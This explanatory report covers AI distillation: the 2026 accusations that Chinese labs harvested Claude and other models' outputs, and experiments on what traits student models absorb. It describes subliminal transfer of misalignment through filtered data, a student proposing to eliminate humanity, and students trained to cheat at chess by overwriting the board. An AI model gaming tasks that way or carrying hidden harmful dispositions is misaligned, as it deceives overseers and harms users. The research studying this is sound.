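*Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compared three teachers, AM-Thinking-v1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1, on the same 1.89 million questions and kept only verified answers. The team that ran the comparison had also built AM-Thinking-v1. The student trained on that model's answers did best on every benchmark, with 84.3 on a 2024 mathematics competition and 65.9 on a coding test. It also wrote longer answers to hard questions and shorter ones to easy questions. Since all the training answers had been verified,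 much of the difference between the students probably came from how their teachers wrote.

Other researchers worry about a "capacity gap", in which a small student learns badly from a teacher far ahead of it. Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for one on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. When the two teachers being compared differed in size, signs of a gap appeared on eight of the eleven tasks where distillation helped. When they differed in the length of their reasoning, signs appeared on only two of ten, so the gap exists but is an unreliable guide to choosing a teacher.

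All three studies evaluate a teacher by its students' accuracy. A developer could follow their advice without learning what the teacher refuses to discuss or which opinions it favours. The reasons in the table are just as practical: skills, languages and computing time. Ai2 did include values in its instructions to its judge, GPT-4o, which it asked to rate answers for honesty and truthfulness. But Ai2 left GPT-4o to decide which answer was more honest, and a judge's ratings of honesty are much harder to check than its mathematics.

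The published record suggests that any transfer of values from teacher to student is more likely a side effect than a deliberate exercise of power, because most developers choose a teacher for its capabilities.

### The accusations of 2026

Published recipes reveal little about companies that prefer not to name their teachers. In February 2026 several American companies began naming developers that they said had used their models as teachers. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic considered fraudulent. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

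Most of this traffic was about skills. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax wanted coding and the use of software tools, and Moonshot wanted those as well as data analysis, computer vision and the ability to operate a computer. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If MiniMax trained on the results, a change Anthropic had made to Claude could have reached MiniMax's users as soon as MiniMax's next release.

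The later figures are larger, and one is less certain. According to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026), Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of about 28.8 million exchanges. In September, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a short summary of another outlet's story about that report, gives a figure of 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba campaign. This third-hand figure would be more than nine times the February total for three labs. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%.

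On 8 September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of copying American models since at least late 2024, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Their lists of alleged teachers include Claude models for all six companies, GPT models for at least five, Google's Gemini for at least three and xAI's Grok for at least two.

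If the lists are right, much of the Chinese industry has used models from a few American labs as teachers, and few of the accused developers seem to have relied on a single teacher. DeepSeek's list has 12 models from four companies, and Moonshot's has 18 entries. Such a mixture would dilute any one teacher's quirks.

The agencies said the alleged copying went beyond code and mathematics to include creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities" for DeepSeek, and customer service dialogue for Alibaba. Tone matters a lot in all of these, and a filter seldom has a single correct answer to check for. A student model is more likely to pick up a teacher's manner from its fiction or advice than from its code.

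But the lists contain apparent mistakes. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on all 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5, one of the 12, until that August, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5, another, until the end of September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so later versions may have learned from later teachers, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period. Moonshot's list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and "Nano Banana", which is a nickname for the same model, as well as gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI gives away. These problems don't refute the general accusation, but they make the advisory weak evidence about which teachers were used to train each model.

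The papers that Reuters found are better evidence on that point, because the developers themselves describe what they did. AsiaOne also quotes a former Alibaba engineer, who says the motive is that a Chinese team can pay for one expensive answer from an American model and use it many times. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were training Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a use the two companies are unlikely to have chosen.

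### When the copier chooses the values

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude in two ways that went beyond copying a skill. It had Claude grade answers against rubrics, making Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks the likely purpose was to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

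Anthropic inferred the purpose. It didn't publish the prompts or break down the 150,000 exchanges by type. It also didn't specify whether Claude was rewriting the questions, the answers or both.

If the inference is right, DeepSeek used Claude's fluency to teach a student model values that DeepSeek chose. For example, when a user asks about a jailed dissident, Claude would normally give some account of the case. But if a developer asks for a reply that would cause no trouble with a Chinese censor, Claude can write something vague and polite that changes the subject. A student trained on thousands of such replies will learn to be vague about dissidents, even though its teacher is not.

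The same can be true of grading. Whoever writes the rubric may decide, for example, that an answer should avoid criticising party leaders, and the judge then only has to detect such criticism. Claude's own preferences would affect the grades only where the rubric was vague.

This is a problem for the idea that the maker of a popular teacher sets the values of all the models that learn from it. Knowing that a student learned from Claude reveals little about the student's politics unless one also knows what the developer asked Claude to write. DeepSeek had a strong reason to care about politically sensitive topics, and it apparently did not accept the teacher's defaults on them. Developers have much less reason to override a teacher on matters they haven't thought about, such as how readily a model apologises or how it weighs a user's wishes against a third party's, and the student is more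 likely to inherit the teacher's defaults on those.

Anthropic also argues that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, such as refusing to help develop biological weapons. It therefore expects skills to transfer more readily than safeguards. This is plausible because a developer who sends Claude millions of coding tasks will see few refusals, and a student model can't imitate behaviour that isn't in its data. But Anthropic reports no test of the claim in its February post, and even if the claim is true, tone and opinions might still transfer.

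### How much difference the copying made

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated how much training data the February figures represent. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives between 150 and 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The fine-tuning dataset of Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to build, had about 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a tenfold increase would be reasonable. So the traffic could have meaningfully improved the two labs' models.

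The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. Lambert's range is plausible because coding agents produce long exchanges, but at 2,000 tokens each the total would be only about 33 billion. The three agencies wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is too imprecise to narrow the estimate.

Lambert doubts that even a large volume was crucial. Adding a teacher's outputs to an existing training process is difficult, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student worse. Much of the progress in leading models also comes from reinforcement learning, which requires the student to generate its own attempts, and another model's text can't replace those. But he accepts that distillation can bring large, quick gains in areas where a lab has no training process of its own.

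Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. At the same length per exchange, it comes to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, about 1% of the other two labs' total. He suspects that a small team was experimenting without most of the company knowing, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that Claude graded answers live during a reinforcement learning run. The small number of exchanges supports this last view. If each exchange graded one answer and each question had 64 answers, as in *DeepSeekMath*, 150,000 exchanges would cover about 2,300 questions.

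A small dataset may be enough to teach values, though. DeepSeek could have used Claude's grades to train a separate reward model, and 150,000 grades would be a reasonable number for that. UltraFeedback, which influenced many open chat models, had 256,000. Teaching a model to avoid a few dozen political topics probably takes even fewer examples. Lambert's argument is convincing about DeepSeek's general abilities, but much less so about narrow habits like this.

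American officials see a much larger effect. One who knew of talks between the American and Chinese governments in Chengdu in July told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, AsiaOne reports. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, has argued that models built this way may be unreliable. In a memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he wrote that foreign companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the result. Both American views could be true, but a method that mostly produces fragile models would be an odd explanation for a narrowing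 gap.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, banned its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 on the orders of its founder, Zhang Yiming, according to a single news report. Stan notes that by August 2026 ByteDance was the one major Chinese lab Anthropic had not accused of distillation, and that several smaller rivals Anthropic had accused had overtaken it. One would expect this if distillation helps a great deal, but the comparison is rough because ByteDance differs from those rivals in many other ways. If the report is accurate, a large developer could decline to use other companies' models as teachers and was prepared to fall behind as a result.

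### Replies and interests

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. In April, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called them "groundless", according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The article also quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who described distillation as a standard industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In private, at the talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, although they made no firm commitments.

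Tian has a point about standard practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept academic distillation of the big companies' models as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. Whether the Chinese labs broke a contract or a law doesn't affect whether a model's values passed to its students, because a student learns the same things from data whether or not its developer was allowed to use it.

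In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable while developing Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a leading model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 36 days before K3. That is still far too short to build a model from nothing, but it is probably long enough to add a teacher's answers to the last stages of training, which strongly affect how a model talks and what it refuses. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers also objected that the government had shown no evidence, and that some of them pointed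 to K3's technical innovations.

The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with the labs it named. It also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argued in its February post that the findings "reinforce the rationale for export controls". The security agencies published their advisory during a trade dispute over the same chips. American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors and artists over their own training data, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. Lambert has an interest too, since he builds open models that rely on other models' outputs. These interests don't make any claim false, but they are a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check.

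### What traffic logs can prove

Anthropic's evidence consists mostly of logs of what its servers received. These can show how many requests came in, what users asked for and which accounts behaved alike. Combined with payment details and other metadata, they can also link accounts to a company. Anthropic had high confidence in its attributions and traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the data.

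The logs don't record what happened to the answers afterwards. A lab might train on them, use them to clean up other data, compare them with its own model's answers, or throw most of them away. Anthropic's case against MiniMax is the strongest of the three because Anthropic could match the timing of the traffic to MiniMax's public product plans. Even there, the logs can't establish what share of the training data came from Claude or what MiniMax filtered out. Finding out would require MiniMax's training records, or tests of the finished model for traces of its teacher.

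A company's logs also cover only its own models, so Anthropic's totals leave out whatever the same labs took from OpenAI or Google. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the totals also do not measure how widespread distillation is in China. When a developer downloads an open-weight teacher such as Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1 and runs it on its own computers, the teacher's maker receives no traffic. Such models may now be the most widely used teachers outside the largest labs, but their influence appears only in the recipes that developers choose to publish.

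## Experiments on what a student takes from its teacher

Researchers can identify a teacher from training recipes and server logs. To find out what the teacher changed in the student, they run controlled experiments that vary only the teacher or one of its traits. The student sometimes copies something that a reader could find in the teacher's text, such as its tone, and sometimes picks up a trait that a reader would not find there. This hidden transfer has attracted more attention than visible imitation, but it is strong only when the teacher and student share a starting model.

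### Learning to like owls from lists of numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire its teacher's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers the teacher generated. They called the effect subliminal learning, and Nature published the work in April 2026. According to Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning*, the researchers made a teacher from an existing model, GPT-4.1 nano in the main experiment, by giving it a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, which never received the owl prompt, on the remaining replies.

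Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose teacher had no favourite. The control student also trained on numbers, so training on numbers alone does not explain the difference.

The researchers then used a misaligned teacher, meaning one that gives harmful or malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. The students still became more likely to give harmful answers. In an example from Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the researchers asked a student what it would do as ruler of the world, and it proposed eliminating humanity.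 (A single answer like this is memorable, but it says nothing about how often such answers occur.)

Another version of the experiment is closer to what developers do. A misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the correct solutions and filtered those strictly. The Decoder reports that a student trained on the remaining solutions still picked up the bad behaviour.

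Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied in Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers did no better than chance at matching them to the traits.

Later work suggests that Hickok was partly right about the numbers but probably wrong about what the students learned from them. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports that a Qwen model instructed to love lions wrote more numbers above 700 than usual, and one instructed to love mice wrote fewer. Across 28 animals, heavier and faster ones tended to produce larger numbers, so the lists did carry some meaning. But when the researchers resampled two teachers' lists so that their average first digits matched, transfer was 104% of its original level.

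The trait transferred mainly through the 12% of tokens to which a raven-loving teacher and a snail-loving teacher gave clearly different probabilities. Training on these tokens alone produced 1.17 times the usual transfer, and leaving them out reduced it to 0.14 times. A developer can't simply delete them, because finding them requires both teachers' probabilities and some idea of which trait to look for.

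Banning suspicious symbols only partly works. When Kim and Choi blocked the snail teacher from writing digits, it began writing "snail" in its lists. After they banned the name, it wrote "snai", and after they banned the first three letters, it wrote things like "snill". In ordinary number lists, banning four telltale features left 64% of the transfer, and banning fourteen left 26%. Interfering with the part of the teacher that writes the trait into its output cut transfer by about half, but this requires access to the teacher's parameters.

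### Why a shared starting model matters

Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that teacher and student start from, and suppose one small training step moves the teacher by $\Delta_T$, making it more likely to answer "owl". Write $J(x)$ for the matrix that translates small changes in the parameters into changes in the output for an input $x$. On a prompt about numbers, the teacher's output then shifts by about $J(x)\Delta_T$. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs moves by

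$$\Delta_S = \eta \sum_x J(x)^{\top} J(x)\,\Delta_T,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying both sides by $\Delta_T$ gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A sum of squares is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. If $\Delta_T$ was the step that best improved the teacher's score on some task, then to a first approximation the student's score on that task can't get worse. This holds even if no input $x$ is related to the task.

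An invented network with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. Both start at zero, the network's output for a number prompt is $a+b$, and its score for "owl" is $b$. Training on owls raises the teacher's $b$ to 0.1, which also raises its number output to 0.1. A student that learns to match this output raises both parameters to 0.05, so its owl score rises to 0.05 without any training on owls. But if the student were a different network, with an owl score of $-b$, learning to match the same teacher's output would lower its score.

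The argument covers one small step and doesn't establish the size of the effect, which might be negligible. It doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated models either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for such transfer in small research models, mostly from the Pythia family. They varied the initial parameters (the random values a network has before pretraining), the order of the pretraining data, model size and model family. They ran each pairing with many training settings and counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

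| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and Olmo, two different families | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the last row, which covers 774 runs, is more than chance, since random variation would produce more than 229 only about one time in twenty. So a shared start isn't strictly necessary, but without one the median rise falls from about 35 percentage points to less than three. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found transfer between different base models and describes it as weak. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models*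 (2026) found no transfer in four tests with a different starting model, in which models with an implanted preference selected the images for a student's training data.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on models' internal activations. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction. If researchers add that shift to a model without the instruction, it behaves much as if it had received the instruction. Students trained on the teacher's numbers developed a closely aligned shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

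This also explains why transfer sometimes fails. Adding the shift for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not make the model name the animal, and students did not learn those preferences. Different models also encode the same idea in different directions. Olmo's own shifts made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen wrote when it had the corresponding traits, so training Olmo on those numbers would do little to push it towards those shifts.

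This considerably limits who can influence a model through the hidden route. The influence passes mainly from one version of a company's model to the next, or between models that developers have built from the same open-weight model. A Chinese lab that trains its own base model on Claude's answers should get very little from Claude this way.

### How strong the effect is in ordinary training

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on. The rank is the number of directions in which the add-on can change each of the model's weight matrices, and it can make a large difference. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. A student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while one whose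 parameters could all change did so 3% of the time.

Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when the students had far more data, so labs with the money for it may not be safe, since they have far more data too. The extra data had to be new, as repeating a small set didn't have the same effect. Penalties for moving away from the starting model made transfer stronger, though a developer would expect such a precaution to weaken it. Feng and colleagues suspect that all these choices favour simple solutions, and that learning to like cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of unusual lists of numbers.

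Favourite animals are also a very simple trait. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested harder ones, always using a teacher and student that started from the same model. They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, had it answer 11,000 unrelated questions, and removed anything about spelling. In the best set-up, a student trained on those answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. A control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

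In their chess experiment, a model could beat a strong program only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. They altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat, and trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the cheating trait.

These results are evidence that hidden transfer extends beyond a preference for owls, but they needed favourable conditions. The chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens as well as its text. On the most difficult skill, predicting the outputs of a random mathematical function, students with those probabilities learned part of the function, while students with text alone learned only the answer format. A model's maker has these probabilities, whereas an outsider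 who buys the model's answers usually gets only text. The maker also has new versions that share a starting model with old ones. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed Cloud's paper for Nature, told Live Science that accidents seem more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

### A topic can pass without the attitude

A liking for owls is meant to represent a value, but most of these experiments could not distinguish it from a tendency to mention owls. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) separated the two by adding teachers told to hate the subject. The students were versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images, and were trained only on numbers.

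In 53 of 56 students, the internal representation of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's subject. An image generator that used a student whose teacher's subject was cats to process its prompts also drew a cat 8.9 percentage points more often for "My favorite cute creature". Colours and art styles hardly changed.

The shift in how students represented pictures was about the same whether the teacher had instructions to love, hate or merely think about the subject. In text, the original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 39% for students of cat-hating teachers. Students did pick up their teachers' attitude to the colour crimson. Those with crimson-loving teachers named it as a favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for those with crimson-hating teachers.

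This makes it hard to generalise from animals to politics. A teacher that disapproves of a party might produce, by the hidden route, a student that mentions the party more but has no particular view of it. Cheating at chess is better evidence that a disposition can pass from teacher to student, because the students acted on it.

### Imitation in plain sight

A student can visibly imitate a teacher even if the two didn't start from the same model. In July 2026 researchers tested whether students adopt a teacher's name as well as its manner. They collected answers written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other teachers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed any answers that mentioned AI models or companies, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers written by people.

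The base version of Olmo 3 32B identified itself as Claude in 2.8% of replies after training on the human answers and in 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the share of replies in which it claimed to be a GPT model from 45.5% to 70.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had little effect on Olmo but made newer Gemma and Qwen base models more likely to identify as Gemini.

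The likely explanation is that base models have already read a great deal of chatbot writing, with the chatbot's name attached. Once training makes a model write like Claude, the name follows. The researchers checked this by having another model rewrite Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, which kept most of the content and destroyed the style. In two of the three models they tried, the effect nearly vanished. The association comes from public text that every lab collects, so it can work between companies whose models share no parameters. (The experiment had one run per set-up and 22 identity questions, so only the large differences mean much.)

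A student also seems to pick up its teacher's working habits. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared the steps that coding agents took when fixing software, such as searching, reading files, editing and running tests. One agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B, was a Qwen model trained on recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work. On a scale from 0 (identical mixtures of steps) to 1 (no overlap), student and teacher were 0.25 apart, while different generations within a single model family were 0.52 apart on average. Student and teacher also shared an unusual habit of running a test straight after creating a file.

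This is only one teacher-student pair, and the comparison doesn't include the Qwen model from before training, so some of the similarity may already have been there. The student was also among the easiest agents to identify from its steps alone, so it could still be told apart from Claude despite the similarity.

A student that copies another model's manner can lose some of its own abilities. In a separate set of experiments, researchers trained students on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests. The students mostly kept their general knowledge and their ability to follow instructions, but some became much worse at difficult mathematics. Qwen models got worse even when the teachers were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so the loss didn't simply come from imitating a teacher that was worse at mathematics.

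The researchers tentatively suggest that a model learns to reason in its own style during reinforcement learning, and reasons badly in another model's style. Several observations fit this explanation. Performance fell most on problems that needed long reasoning, and training on another model's number lists did much less harm than training on its prose. Briefly training the student on answers it had written before training on the teacher's output usually restored most of its ability. When the researchers let all the parameters change, Qwen students recovered fully, but a large Llama model recovered only partly.

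That quick recovery counts against the idea that a choice of teacher is hard to reverse, at least for style. But the developer must still have the original model and notice that something is wrong. A developer can detect lost mathematical ability with a math benchmark but may miss a change in how the model gives advice.

A student can also lose ability because its teacher's guidance is poor. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had a small Qwen3 model write several answers to each question and checked which answers a larger Qwen3 teacher's probabilities favoured. On a set of hard knowledge questions, the training signal favoured a wrong answer over a right one in 66% of cases with the largest teacher and 60% with the smallest. On mathematics, the figures were below 40%.

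Zhan and colleagues also showed that a maker can control how well others learn from its model. They trained the teacher $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$R_{\text{task}} - \beta\,D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) + \eta\,D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_C),$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards good answers, $\pi_T$ is the teacher before this training, $\pi_C$ is a model that stands in for likely students, and $D$ is the KL divergence. A negative $\eta$ pulls the teacher closer to its students and makes it easier to learn from. A positive $\eta$ pushes it away, and students trained on the result collapsed while the teacher itself still performed well. A company that could do this reliably to a commercial model would have a say over who learns from it, which makers of popular teachers currently lack.

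### Refusals, censorship and opinions

Anthropic expects distillation to pass on skills more readily than safeguards. The identity experiment included a small, related test of whether a student that calls itself Claude also adopts Claude's positions.

The student was a large Qwen3.5 model that Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. After one pass of training on Claude's everyday answers, it identified as Claude in 40.3% of replies, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. The researchers then asked it 20 questions about topics that are sensitive in China, five times each. Claude and GPT-4o almost never asserted the Chinese government's position. The student had taken on Claude's style but kept the political positions from Alibaba's training. It asserted the government's position significantly more often than the other two models, and it called Taiwan an inalienable part of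 China in all five of its answers about the island.

This fits Anthropic's expectation, since everyday answers would contain little on these topics for the student to copy. It also means a model's claim to be Claude is poor evidence about its values. But the result comes from one student that already had strong political training. A base model without that training might change more.

A student does pick up opinions when the teacher's text carries some trace of them. In a design called phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also used, researchers instruct a teacher to favour the United Kingdom, for example, and have it answer ordinary questions. They then delete every answer that refers to the country, using a judge that knows what to look for. Students still acquire the preference, even when they come from a different model family than the teacher. Follow-up studies found that the remaining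 answers keep subtle signs of the preference, which people and language models can often spot by reading them. The result is therefore closer to visible imitation than to the owl experiments, even though the judge missed those signs. A developer who collects a teacher's advice or essays would have similar tools for filtering out opinions, and usually wouldn't know which opinions to look for.

Refusals are harder to pass on by accident because they depend on the request. A model with a useful safeguard has to refuse to help with a biological weapon but still answer a question about flu vaccines. The nearest controlled test is another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, who trained a teacher to reply in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students that shared the teacher's starting model and were trained on its number lists replied in French to 23.5% of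 prompts with women's names and to none of those with men's. So a conditional rule can pass through unrelated data. However, a safeguard that worked only a quarter of the time would be close to useless, while a tendency to cheat or give harmful advice that often would be a serious problem.

The six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers are an obvious place to look for inherited censorship. They started from Qwen2.5 and Llama, while R1 started from DeepSeek's own base model, so the hidden route should contribute little. If they avoid the same subjects as R1, the text of the 800,000 examples is the more likely source. The Llama students are the better test, because a Qwen student that evades a question about Tiananmen Square may have learned to do so from Alibaba's training before it saw R1's answers. Meta, which makes Llama, had no comparable reason to train its model to evade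 the question.

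## Experiments with reward models and judges as the training signal

A student trained on a judge's scores for many rounds may adopt the judge's preferences. It may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its scores rise in both cases.

### Reward models inherit values from their base models

Developers train a reward model on choices between answers. Christian and colleagues tested whether its scores reflect much besides the values of whoever made those choices. They used ten leading open-weight reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They gave each model 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing ever and half for the worst, and recorded how it ranked possible one-word answers. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad values: agency, which concerns individual goals ("success",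 "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

Llama-based models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing", and Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing". The two families' average rankings differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time, so the families overlap a lot.

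The difference is easier to see among the highest-scoring words, where it matters most for training. The top ten words for Gemma-based models included, on average, five about communion and none about agency. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 about communion and 2.33 about agency.

The preference data can't fully explain which responses a reward model favors. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same data, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based model to variants of "Love". The researchers later found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma chat models give to these words, and in the base models before any assistant training.

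They also checked how large this difference is compared with everything else that separates the two families. As in direct preference optimisation, the log of the ratio of two models' probabilities can serve as a reward score. The raw ratio overstates differences between tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, its score is

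$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a weighted score of 0.0000035. One that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a log ratio of 1.1 and a weighted score of 0.44. By weighted score, "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the two words usually ranked at or near opposite ends of the whole vocabulary. The gap between them mostly grew with model size.

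Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that counteracting the difference takes roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Even that wasn't enough for Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma. A Llama and Gemma pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also kept a wide gap, though their training method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

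These experiments measured the reward models' scores but did not train a student on them. A student should pick up some of the bias, since training favours whatever scores higher, but a bias in naming the greatest thing ever may not affect advice on a very different question, such as whether to leave one's family for a better job. A developer who builds both the student and the reward model on Llama may also introduce Llama's bias twice, through the starting model and through the scores.

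### Judges notice similar things but weigh them differently

Written instructions rarely settle every conflict between good qualities, even though they seem to make a judge easier to control than a reward model. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how judges resolve such conflicts by having 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity, humour and level of detail.

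When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. (These figures exclude two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first.) One pair of answers about home workouts split 19 judges 8 to 11, yet all 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 who judged insight consistently found the first more insightful.

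Cao and colleagues described each judge's priorities with a logistic model,

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_a w_a d_a\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $b$ is a constant, and $d_a$ is 1 if answer A has more of attribute $a$, -1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge has no consistent view. The weight $w_a$ is how much the attribute counts. Suppose A is more insightful and B more specific, and leave out $b$. A judge with invented weights of 1.2 for insight and 0.8 for specificity chooses A with probability $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%. Swap the weights and the figure is 40%, though the judge has noticed exactly the same things.

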